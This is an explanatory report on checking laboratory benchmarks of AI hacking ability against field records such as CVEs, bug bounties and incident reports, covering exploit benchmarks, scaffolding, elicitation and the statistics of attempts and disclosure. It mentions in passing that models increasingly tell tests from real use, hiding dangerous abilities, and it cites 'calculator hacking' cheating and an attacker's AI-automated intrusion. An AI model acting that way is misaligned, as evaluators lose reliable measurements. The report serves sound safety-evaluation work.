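# Using Field Reports to Check Laboratory Tests of AI Hacking Ability

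## What laboratory cyber tests measure and what the field records

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack and use the results to decide what safeguards it needs. In these laboratory evaluations, the developer, or a tester it appoints, sets the conditions, runs the model on a fixed set of tasks and counts the successes. A field report is any record of what people achieved with a model on real software or targets outside such a test. Examples include a payment for a reported flaw, a credit in a public database, a security team's account of a month's work, a boast on a criminal forum and the traces of an attack.

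Laboratory results matter because most large developers have published capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or limit release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, compared its members' thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Most describe either a model that can carry out a whole attack without human help or one that gives large uplift to people with little expertise. Uplift is the improvement in what someone achieves with AI over what they would achieve without it, or with an earlier model. Meta's first threshold is the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. That threshold describes an outcome in the real world, whereas the tests run in sealed containers on a developer's servers.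 The Forum says it is still an open question how performance on the tests translates into risk.

### From a flaw to an exploit

Suppose a program opens picture files, each with a caption and a header that gives the caption's length. The programmer reserved 64 bytes of memory for the caption, but the code copies as many bytes as the header specifies without checking that they fit. If the header specifies 500 bytes, the program writes the last 436 over whatever is next in memory. This flaw is a buffer overflow, and finding an unknown flaw in software is called vulnerability discovery. The finder usually supports the claim with a proof of concept, in this case a picture file that crashes the program.

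Exploit development is the work of turning a known flaw into a working means of attack. The attacker studies the memory beyond the 64 bytes, which often includes a return address, the place the program will jump to when it has finished with the caption. If the attacker chooses the surplus bytes well, the program jumps to instructions the attacker wants to run. Modern systems make this hard. A "stack canary" is a secret value next to the return address, and the program checks that value before it jumps. Address randomisation moves code and data each time the program starts, so the attacker does not know where to direct the program. Getting past both usually takes a second weakness that leaks the contents of memory. Some flaws never let an attacker do more than crash the program.

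Epoch AI, a research group, treats the two abilities separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) because an attacker needs both and a model may improve at one much faster than the other. Most public benchmarks measure the second.

### Four kinds of test

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) assembles 40 capture-the-flag puzzles from competitions for human hackers. In one, the model receives the address of a login page and a copy of the site's source files. One file reveals the username and password (both "admin"). Another checks the one-time passcode so loosely that it accepts the value "true". A model that spots both flaws can log in, and the server then returns a secret string, the flag. An automatic check gives one point for the right string and none for anything else. *Cybench* measures each puzzle's difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed, which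 ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The login puzzle requires little searching, because somebody planted the flaw, the folder holds only eight files, and the model knows that a solution exists and what it looks like. The Frontier Model Forum adds that training data may include published solutions.

Reproduction tests use flaws that people or machines have already found in real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 of them from 188 open-source projects. The projects are mostly written in C and C++, and the flaws are memory errors like the overflow above. The model receives a short description of the flaw, the project's code from before the fix, and a running copy to test. It must write an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one, which shows that it hit the intended flaw. The main score comes from this setting, in which the description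 narrows down where to look. In the hardest setting the model gets only the code, and in the easiest it also gets the fix. A pass shows that the model can trigger a flaw somebody else found, but not whether the flaw would be useful to an attacker. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same research group, uses 920 flaws and also tests discovery and repair.

In exploit-building tests, the model must do more than reproduce a crash. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a crashing input, which it must turn into a working exploit. The test covers 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has two hours and one attempt to fetch a flag that only unauthorised code could reach, and an AI judge then reads the transcript to check that it used the assigned flaw.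 Standard defences are off in the main run. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 V8 flaws, leaves every deployed defence on, supplies the fix but no crashing input, and allows 300 turns. Instead of giving a single verdict, it scores progress in 16 steps, from running the faulty line at all, through crashing the engine and gaining control of its memory, to running arbitrary code. This is the one case where the tested work also has a market price, because Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws against the V8 version then in use.

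The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym depends heavily on how success is defined. The model captured 210 flags, 120 by using the assigned flaw and 90 by another route. When the testers repeated the 120 with defences on, 21 still worked. An attacker has no reason to care which flaw works, so 210 may be the better measure of what an attacker could do, although it comes from undefended programs. The counts of 120 and 21 are more useful to a defender who wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is. The success rate is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many of the benchmark's 898 flaws permit a full exploit. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70% do, in which case a score of 13% on all the flaws would be about 21% on the exploitable ones.

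The fourth kind of test is a simulated network, or cyber range. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, builds ranges that start after an intruder has gained a first foothold. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Testers count the steps completed or the runs that reach the end. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, AISI reported that the range had no defenders or defensive tools and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether a model that finished the range could attack a well-defended system.

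Newer ranges close part of that gap with stronger defences. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds AI defenders, which in some set-ups stopped the attacker from capturing any flags. In December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest range, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route through it.

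In nearly all laboratory tests, the tester chooses the software that the model works on. Criminals can try ten thousand companies and attack the three that forgot to update, and bug hunters choose targets where they expect luck or money. Fixing the target lowers the model's score by ruling out a search for easier ones, but also raises it because the target is certain to contain something to find. The tests also leave out the work of dealing with wrong answers, which a program discards on a benchmark but someone has to read in the field.

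### How testers arrive at a score

The plainest score is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt. Testers often prefer best-of-many scoring, which counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in twelve attempts. This calculation holds for a single task but can mislead for a whole benchmark, because a model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 10% however often it tries. Epoch AI's survey of benchmarks records that OpenAI runs each capture-the-flag task 16 times and reports pass@12, while the survey's figures for AISI's ranges are single-attempt averages. AISI's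 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which is 30% as a single-attempt average but a success if only the best attempt counts. Best-of-many scoring suits an attacker who can fail unnoticed and try again, while pass@1 is more realistic when the first failure would alert defenders.

Each attempt also has a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write, counted in word fragments. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limit to 50 million tokens for capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million for The Last Ones, and found that larger budgets increased scores substantially. Newer models gained the most, so tests with a fixed low budget miss more of a model's ability with each generation. AISI nonetheless keeps a cap of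 2.5 million tokens on one of its task suites so that it can compare models over the years. Other testers limit time or turns. Lee and Brumley object to time limits, noting that under ExploitGym's two-hour limit some models got about eight times as many turns as others.

A model works through a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. In ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 achieved full code execution on one flaw when run through OpenAI's own command-line tool, but fell just short on the same flaw in the plain set-up. Choosing a scaffold is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, which can also involve prompting, training or a larger budget. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test got out of a model and what others get out of the same model.

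A model can score low for reasons other than lack of ability. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and Claude Opus 4.7 often gave up early after judging a flaw unexploitable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Safeguards also complicate comparison with the field. The ExploitGym runs took place with OpenAI's filters off. With the default filters and prompt, all of GPT-5.5's exploit attempts failed. Most field reports come from ordinary customers, who use the filtered product.

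A test also stops being useful when it is saturated, meaning that models do so well on it that their scores no longer show which is better. This can happen below 100% because some tasks are faulty. On AISI's suite, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, even under the low cap. Saturation is worst for vulnerability discovery. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code and used companies' published vulnerabilities instead.

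### From finder to attacker

One of ExploitGym's V8 flaws shows how a real vulnerability becomes a benchmark task. ClusterFuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service, reported it in October 2025 with a five-line script that crashed a debugging build of V8. The script caused only a harmless error in the version that users run. V8's developers fixed the flaw and, as is common, included a test containing the input that triggered it. The benchmark's makers took their crashing input from that test. GPT-5.4 turned the input into a working exploit when several of V8's defences were off, but could not do so when they were on.

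In this case the finder and the vendor were the same company. An outside finder writes to the vendor in private, perhaps through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of vulnerabilities. The vendor's staff try to reproduce the flaw, accept or reject the report, and prepare a patch if they accept it. The flaw receives a CVE, a numbered public record, from a CNA, an organisation authorised to issue CVEs. The CNA is often the vendor itself. Once the patch is out, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack machines that have not been updated. When there is evidence that a flaw has been used in real attacks, it becomes a known exploited vulnerability, or KEV. Sometimes attackers find the flaw first, and the vendor learns of it from the break-in.

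Each stage leaves a different kind of field report, with different holes in it.

| Stage | Field report | What it tends to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Practitioners' accounts and comparisons of models | Searches that found nothing |
| Report to the vendor | Bug bounty records, with payments and the valid rate (the share of reports that describe a real vulnerability) | The finder's hours and costs |
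| CVE record and patch | Public entries, release notes, credits to finders | Which model helped, and how much |
| Attack | Incident investigations, KEV lists, criminals' claims | Attacks that failed or that nobody noticed |

Field records leave out some of the flaws that AI agents find. The CyberGym team's agents found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities. When the team published, maintainers had patched ten of them and four had CVE numbers, so a count of CVEs would have missed the other 30. Field records also often omit the number of attempts or the amount of money behind a count of successes. A vulnerability database looks the same whether ten flaws cost $1,000 or $1 million to find.

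### Calibrating a score, falsifying a conclusion

Calibrating a score means learning what it predicts. Suppose three successive models score 10, 20 and 40% on an exploit-building test, and a security team gives each the same budget and the same real programs, then counts the working exploits. If the counts rise with the scores, the team can use the next model's score to forecast its count, with a margin of error. If the first two models produce no exploits and the third produces a dozen, the team learns that the useful range of scores starts somewhere above 20%. Either conclusion requires a known denominator (here, the budget and the programs tried), as well as the same version of each model and the same safeguard settings in the test and in the field. It also requires several models, because one model's result can't show how exploit counts change with scores.

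A field report can falsify the conclusion a laboratory draws from a test score, for example that a model cannot build exploits for hardened software and so falls below a threshold, but not the score itself. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a test makes the task easy, failure is informative and success is only a weak sign of risk, because a model that clearly fails the simple version is unlikely to manage the real one. Laboratories rely on that reasoning when they rule out a danger. A single well-documented case of the same model doing what a laboratory concluded it could not do would refute that conclusion, provided that a skilled human did not do the hard part. Conclusions about "significant" uplift are much harder to falsify because, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, developers have no agreed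 meaning for the word. Until they settle on one, a laboratory can accept almost any field report without changing its conclusion.

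## What a field report can prove about a test result

One verified exploit for an up-to-date browser refutes the conclusion that a model cannot build one, no matter how many attempts it took. To verify it, someone independent has to run the exploit and see it work, and the logs must record which model built it and how much humans helped.

Failures are much weaker evidence that a model can't do something than successes are that it can. A security team that spends an afternoon with a model and finds nothing has learned little, because the next attempt or a better scaffold might have succeeded. But after 5,000 logged failures, the team could fairly conclude that the model succeeds very rarely, if at all, on targets like theirs.

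A lack of reports is harder to interpret than a reported failure. If nobody reports a browser exploit in the three months after a model's release, the model may be unable to build one, but it may also be that nobody tried, or that people who found one are waiting for a patch or have sold it. *Missing data as data* illustrates the problem with burglaries. If 99% of a population report no burglaries, burglary there is probably rare, but the same answer from only 10% is much weaker evidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review drug trials, recommends asking of any trial that found no side effects how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. For AI hacking, the equivalent questions are how many attempts people made and whether anyone would have heard of a success.

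### Attempts, publication and credit

The number of successes that the public can attribute to AI is, on average,

*R* = *N* × *p* × *v* × *a*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *p* the success rate per attempt, *v* the chance that a success is public by the cut-off date, and *a* the chance that the public record credits AI. Only *p* reflects the model's ability, and it also depends on the targets, the scaffold and the people involved. A laboratory can estimate *p* directly because it knows *N*, the denominator that most field reports lack.

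The table follows an invented model through two years in which its ability does not change.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (*N*) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Successes at *p* = 2% | 20 | 200 |
| Public by the cut-off date (*v* = 0.5 in both years) | 10 | 100 |
| Credited to AI (*a* = 0.4, then 0.6) | 4 | 60 |

The public count rises fifteenfold, with a factor of ten from the extra attempts and a factor of 1.5 from people's greater readiness to credit AI. An analyst who knew both factors could divide 15 by 10 and by 1.5 and correctly find that the success rate had not changed. If the analyst knew the change in credit but knew only that attempts had grown somewhere between threefold and thirtyfold, the success rate might have more than tripled or fallen to a third. The count can also stay the same when the success rate improves. If *p* doubled to 4% while overloaded maintainers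 published only a quarter of the successes by the cut-off date, 1,000 attempts would again yield four public successes.

The formula simplifies in a few ways. *R* is an average, and when the average is four, chance alone will produce anything from one to eight in most years. Two attempts that find the same flaw lead to one public record, so the count grows more slowly than *N* once the easy flaws have gone. The factor *a* is low partly for reasons unrelated to AI, since the official CVE record names no finder at all for more than half of vulnerabilities, as Mosk (2026) found in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

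### How a laboratory zero and a field success can both be right

Suppose a laboratory runs a model 20 times on a task and it fails every time. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 attempts the bound is about 14%, so a model that succeeds one time in eight could plausibly have failed all 20 attempts in the laboratory. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect that the researchers fear. For larger samples the bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation that medical statisticians call the rule of three.

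If the true success rate is 1%, the laboratory has an 82% chance of seeing no successes in 20 attempts. Bug hunters who make 500 attempts have a better than 99% chance of at least one success, and will average five. The two results are therefore consistent, and the bug hunters would be wrong to conclude that the laboratory ran its test badly. The laboratory is wrong only if it reports "0 of 20" as meaning that the AI cannot do the task.

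Some real scores of zero come from even smaller samples. On Cooling Tower, another of AISI's simulated networks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the end in three of ten attempts and every other model failed all ten, according to Epoch AI. Ten failures in ten attempts put an upper bound of 26% on a model's success rate. If Mythos Preview and one rival were equally able and succeeded three times in their twenty combined attempts, all three successes would belong to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The result is therefore some evidence that Mythos Preview is better than that rival, but it doesn't show that the rival can't reach the end.

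To get the upper bound below 1%, a laboratory needs 299 failures in a row, and for 0.1% it needs about 3,000. That is slow when each attempt takes hours. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose extrapolating instead. They estimate the probability that each query in a test produces the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. Their forecasts covered behaviours including power-seeking actions and help with dangerous chemistry. Exploit development takes many steps that depend on one another, so the method would need to be checked separately for that task.

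These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Repeated attempts on one target may violate this assumption, because a model can misread the program the same way every time and fail 500 times for that one reason. Field users are less likely to have this problem because they change the prompt, the scaffold and, most importantly, the target.

A claim about a model's success rate is harder to refute than a claim that the model cannot succeed at all. Suppose the laboratory had concluded that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time. A single success would be consistent with that. Five successes in 100 logged attempts would contradict it, because a model with a 1% success rate does that well only about three times in a thousand. If the number of attempts is unknown, five successes don't refute the claim, since the bug hunters may have tried 50,000 times.

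### What distorts the count

Even if a report states how many attempts were made, its success rate can mislead when only successful teams publish. Imagine that fifty teams each make 20 attempts with a model that succeeds once in a thousand. Together they can expect one success. The team that gets it reports one success in 20 attempts, a rate of 5%, and the other 49 publish nothing. Readers see a rate fifty times too high, although nobody has misreported anything. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to decide how common a side effect is. A voluntary report can reveal that a side effect exists, just as one exploit can reveal an ability, but even many such reports are a poor guide to frequency.

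Commercial motives affect both *v* and *a*. A company that sells AI security tools has good reason to publish its successes quickly and to credit AI for them. A bug hunter with a profitable method would rather keep it from competitors, and a criminal hides nearly everything. Money can also influence which comparisons get published, because the developer of a restricted model gains if the model looks unique, while a firm that relies on other models gains if those look just as good. These motives matter little for a claim of existence, since a working exploit works no matter who published it, but they matter a great deal for anyone who counts announcements.

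A surge in spending raises *N*. Epoch AI suggests this may explain the jump in published flaws after Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to secure important software with Mythos Preview, which included up to $100 million in usage credits. Flaws per dollar would be a fairer measure than the number of flaws, but it falls during a campaign as the easily found flaws run out, so a small campaign can look more efficient than a large one with the same model.

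The order in which people use models also matters, because maintainers fix the flaws that earlier tools find. Suppose a program contains 20 findable flaws, and the first model finds 15, which the maintainers fix. A better model could have found 18 of the original 20, but 14 of those are already fixed, so it finds only four. The public record then shows fewer finds for the stronger model. Something like this may have happened with curl, a heavily audited library that several AI scanners had reportedly searched before Mythos Preview found a single low-severity flaw in it.

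The CyberGym study allows a rough estimate of how much harder it is to find flaws in cleaned software. When Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 old code with a known flaw inside and no description of it, the model triggered that flaw in 3.5% of cases. They then ran the same model on the latest versions of 431 projects, all covered by Google's automated bug-finding service. These contained 1,748 programs to attack, and the model found seven previously unknown flaws, or about 0.4 per hundred programs, roughly a ninth of the earlier rate. The earlier rate would have been far too optimistic as a forecast of these field results, though it better reflects how well the model does on neglected code.

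Publication lag lowers *v*, especially for the newest model. Finders commonly give a vendor 90 days to prepare a fix. If an analyst in July compares models released in January and June, most of what people found with the June model is still secret. Counting each model's finds the same length of time after release removes some of the bias. The number of flaws found can far exceed the number disclosed. Anthropic reported that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk estimates that access to the model added about 470 public disclosures a month. The two figures cover different sets of organisations, so their ratio only roughly indicates *v*, but *v* after one month may well have been closer to 5% than to 50%.

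The lag can also change during a study. For the companies with access, Mosk finds that the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22. Even if they had found flaws at a constant rate, a cut of that size would have brought forward almost two months' worth of disclosures and produced a temporary spike. Mosk's data point to new discoveries instead, because flaws that had waited longer than three months did not make up a larger share of disclosures. Mosk acknowledges that this measure can understate the time since discovery, because a vendor may wait until the fix is ready before it reserves a number.

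Human help is the most common reason it is hard to tell whose ability a field report demonstrates. One AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. Bengio and colleagues cite the case as evidence of partly autonomous attacks. But the share of effort automated does not show who did the hard part. If people chose the target and supplied the one insight that made the attack work, the case would be weak evidence against a laboratory's judgment that the model could not attack alone.

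Laboratory tests can also understate risk by leaving people out. Bengio and colleagues note that this can happen when a model fails at a point that any human could easily get past. On CyberGym, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini scored only about 2.5%, partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation. Nobody was there to answer during the test, but a criminal using the model would have told it to continue.

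### Attributing a trend to AI

Attack statistics also rarely record whether the attacker used AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes this as a major gap in the evidence. Most knowledge of attackers' AI use comes from incident reports and security companies' threat reports, which seldom allow confident attribution. A rise in recorded attacks might come from AI, better detection, or something unrelated.

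The report's table of trends from 2024 to 2025 shows why the size of an increase is a bad guide to its cause. Identity-based attacks, which exploit people's accounts and credentials, rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and the report judges that AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes. Ten major ransomware groups stole 93% more data, but the report considers AI's contribution to that increase limited and probably secondary to other causes. The evidence for AI's role in phishing is stronger because AI systems can clearly write persuasive messages and several sources describe many different groups using them to do so. For data theft, the report has scattered cases, although it adds that some of those attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without AI.

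A comparison group can rule out some rival explanations for a rise in reported attacks. If better detection caused the rise, reports of attacks using methods that AI does not help with should have risen too. Mosk applies the same logic to defenders, comparing companies that had Mythos Preview with Chinese companies that Anthropic's terms excluded. But this comparison still measures only public disclosures, which depend on discovery, validation and the decision to publish.

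### Criterion and predictive validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem with aptitude tests. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the standard procedure. The investigator gives people the test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome that matters, called the criterion, and computes the correlation between the two. The study examines predictive validity if the criterion is measured later, and concurrent validity if it is measured at about the same time as the test. Together these are now usually called criterion validity. In the paper's example, an employer may care about an applicant's score on a block-manipulation test only for what it predicts. A laboratory is interested in captured flags for the same reason. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies predictive validity to AI, where it means that a score predicts performance in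 real deployment.

The CyberGym study includes a small test of criterion validity (whether benchmark scores match real-world performance) on a known number of projects. Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the same 431 projects. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, which manual checks reduced to 22 distinct new flaws, compared with 16 crashes and seven flaws for GPT-4.1. On the benchmark itself, GPT-5 scored 22% and GPT-4.1 about 9%. The team concludes that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability.

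Two models are too few to support so strong a conclusion, because a benchmark that ranked models at random would put two in the right order half the time. It would rank three models correctly one time in six, and five models one time in 120, so a few more models would have made the evidence much stronger. The result also depended on how much GPT-5 was allowed to reason. With minimal reasoning, it scored under 8% on the benchmark, below GPT-4.1. If the team had used that score as the prediction and then let GPT-5 reason at length in the field, the benchmark would have ranked the two models wrongly.

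It is also unclear which field measure should serve as the criterion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of a different AI risk, does not assess criterion validity because no accepted gold-standard measure exists. Hacking does have outcomes that people can check, such as a crash or a stolen file, but CVE counts, bounty payments and successful attacks may all rank models differently. Cronbach and Meehl warn that sometimes "the criterion is no more valid than the test". When two measures of the same thing disagree, the correlation alone cannot show which one is wrong. If a model has a high exploit score but appears in few CVE records, the benchmark may be too easy or the records may be updated too slowly.

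Rough field counts could help testers pick out which cyber benchmarks are worth refining, even if the counts are never good enough to serve as a final standard. Touch did something similar for the thermometer. People first trusted mercury because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and it then proved so much more consistent than touch that they stopped using touch to check it.

OpenAI has carefully tested whether pre-release results predict a model's behaviour after release, though for misbehaviour rather than hacking. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They measured how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies and used those rates to forecast its behaviour after release. For GPT-5.4, they froze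 the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, then applied the same automated graders to real traffic after release. Across three releases, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than the simple guess that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Much of the correlation must therefore come from some misbehaviours always being common and others always rare. But among the 11 kinds whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method beat the simple guess for eight. A cyber benchmark should likewise be compared with the guess that the next model will find about as many flaws per dollar as the last one. The benchmark is useful to the extent that it predicts better than that guess.

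The worst forecast, for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product. With those removed, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. If the same is true of computer hacking, a mismatch in tools or scaffold between the laboratory and the field could easily hide a real difference between models.

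### A field test that could refute a laboratory

A laboratory first has to make a claim that can turn out false, by stating a success rate, a budget, a type of target and how much human help is allowed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) distinguishes internal validity, whether a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure, from external validity, whether that ability carries over to real use. The wording of the claim determines which of these a low token limit affects. If the laboratory claims to have measured the most a model can do, a low limit makes the score itself misleading. If it claims only to have measured one combination of model, scaffold and budget, the score may be accurate, but attackers with more money can use a different combination.

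Suppose a laboratory concludes that its model can build working exploits for fewer than 1% of recent flaws in a hardened browser, at $500 a flaw and with no human help. An outside team checks this conclusion. Someone else draws 200 of the recent flaws at random, so that the team cannot pick easy ones. The team uses the same version of the model with the same safeguard settings, and spends no more than $500 on each flaw. Before it starts, it registers the number of attempts, the closing date and the definition of success, and promises to publish the results whatever they are. It keeps full logs. Experts from outside the team read the logs for signs of human help and rerun every exploit.

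The team can also decide in advance how many successes would justify rejecting the laboratory's claim. If the true rate is 1%, as the laboratory claims, the chance of six or more successes in 200 attempts is below 2%, so six would be good grounds to reject the claim. If the true rate is 5%, the team will get at least six successes about 94% of the time. The team should be free to use a better scaffold than the laboratory did, within the budget, because a gap in elicitation is one of the errors it is looking for.

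Vulnerability discovery needs more record-keeping, because nobody knows in advance how many flaws a program contains. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) sets out a method for evaluating AI agents that do penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). It measures precision (the share of reported flaws that are real), recall (the share of known flaws that the agent finds) and duplicate reports. Experts add newly confirmed flaws to the list of known ones, and the agent runs several times because its results vary. Supporting a claim about uplift also requires a second group that works on the same targets without the model, or with an older one. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested professionals and AI agents in a live company environment, which shows that such comparisons are feasible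 outside a laboratory.

Targets must be neither trivial nor nearly impossible to hack. Mougan and colleagues list sensitivity, the ability to detect real changes in performance, among the marks of a useful evaluation, and a test has no sensitivity if every model fails it. Even with well-chosen targets, the browser test can refute the laboratory's claim more easily than it can confirm it. Six successes would refute the claim that the success rate is under 1%, but 200 failures would not confirm it, because the upper bound would still be 1.5%.

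## Outside re-runs with better tools and unseen targets

Even 200 failures are weak evidence of a model's limits if the testers gave it poor tools. Several outside teams have taken a model with a low published score, changed the software around it, and obtained a much higher score.

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a well-known early case, tested whether models could exploit memory flaws. The published success rates were 5% for buffer overflows and 24% for more advanced memory corruption. Meta's team ran the models at default settings and meant the results as a demonstration of the tests, not a thorough survey. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, described Project Naptime, a scaffold that imitates how a human researcher works. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that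 Naptime raised the two rates to 100% and 76%. Practitioners still use the same methods, although the 2024 models are long obsolete.

### What a scaffold adds

Cloud Wars, a technology news site, lists Naptime's tools, which include a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. To hijack the picture program with the 64-byte caption, a model has to know how many bytes separate the caption from the return address. A model that sees only the source code has to estimate that distance, and a small error ruins the exploit. With a debugger, it can run the program on an overlong caption and see where the extra bytes landed. With the code browser, it can find every other function that handles the caption's length, including one that might reject large values. It can then use Python to write the picture file with exactly the right bytes.

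Automatic checking helps because software can confirm a crash or a captured flag without human judgement. The model can drop a failed idea and try another, and the scaffold can discard false findings before a person reads them. Checking also makes parallel attempts worthwhile. If ten attempts yield one working exploit and nine broken ones, software can pick out the working one, so nobody has to go through all ten.

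Petrov and Volkov describe a second case, from Palisade Research, where they work. GPT-4o had a published success rate of up to 40% on a benchmark called InterCode-CTF, and a Palisade team raised it to 92% in five weeks. Some of that gain may be specific to the benchmark, because people who spend five weeks on one set of puzzles learn which tools those puzzles need.

### Palisade's two competitions

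Palisade then invited outsiders to do the elicitation. Its first competition, AI vs. Humans, ran for 48 hours in March 2025 on the training platform Hack The Box, with a prize fund of $7,500. Entrants faced 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), all of which they could solve on their own computers. Palisade set the difficulty so that one of its own agents would solve about half, but that agent solved 14. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The best AI agent came 20th among 403 registered teams, 158 of which solved at least one challenge.

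The four agents that solved 19 challenges took very different amounts of work to build. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, while an individual entrant spent 17 hours on theirs. Palisade simply gave Claude Code, Anthropic's off-the-shelf coding tool, a prompt for this kind of puzzle. Because these agents left only one challenge unsolved, we can't tell from the results whether the 500 hours made CAI more capable.

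Five days later, the agents' results diverged in Cyber Apocalypse, a harder competition with 62 challenges and 8,129 registered human teams. CAI solved 20 challenges and finished in roughly the top tenth, while Palisade's Claude Code agent solved five. About two thirds of the challenges required interacting with a remote machine, which Palisade's scaffold could not do, so its agent could attempt only about 20. Its score of five out of 62 therefore mostly reflects the scaffold's limitation, not the model's hacking ability.

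Neither event isolates the effect of the scaffold, because the organisers did not hold the model constant. The best entry also doesn't establish the upper limit of AI hacking ability, because many specialist firms did not compete. Palisade invited nine startups that build AI hacking tools and none accepted, although CAI's team, also from a startup, entered uninvited. Palisade suspects that such firms can prove themselves in other ways, such as through bug bounty rankings.

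### GPT-5 in two set-ups

In the system card it released with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported testing the model on more than 100 public capture-the-flag puzzles and on five simulated networks, with 30 attempts at each network. The main version, gpt-5-thinking, did about as well as the earlier o3 on the puzzles and beat none of the networks without hints. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 was below its threshold for high cyber risk, but cautioned that better scaffolding could raise the scores substantially. The results already hinted at this, since the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini beat one network twice, and OpenAI thought the likely reason was that the larger model's runs were typically shorter.

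The same month, XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests, put GPT-5 into its own system. The system has tools designed for language models, separate agents for different kinds of flaw, a coordinator that decides what to try next, and validators that check each exploit. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported that the pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. The agent also hacked nearly twice as many live targets from the bug bounty platform HackerOne as before in the same time. The false positive rate for file-reading flaws fell from 18% to zero. The median exploit took 17 steps instead of 24, but GPT-5 may not have done less work, because it also put longer sequences of commands into a single step.

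De Moor and Ziegler conclude that GPT-5 had abilities that OpenAI's tests did not bring out. Separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's would require four measurements on the same tasks with the same budget, as in this invented example.

| | Laboratory scaffold | Practitioner scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 50% |
| New model | 32% | 75% |

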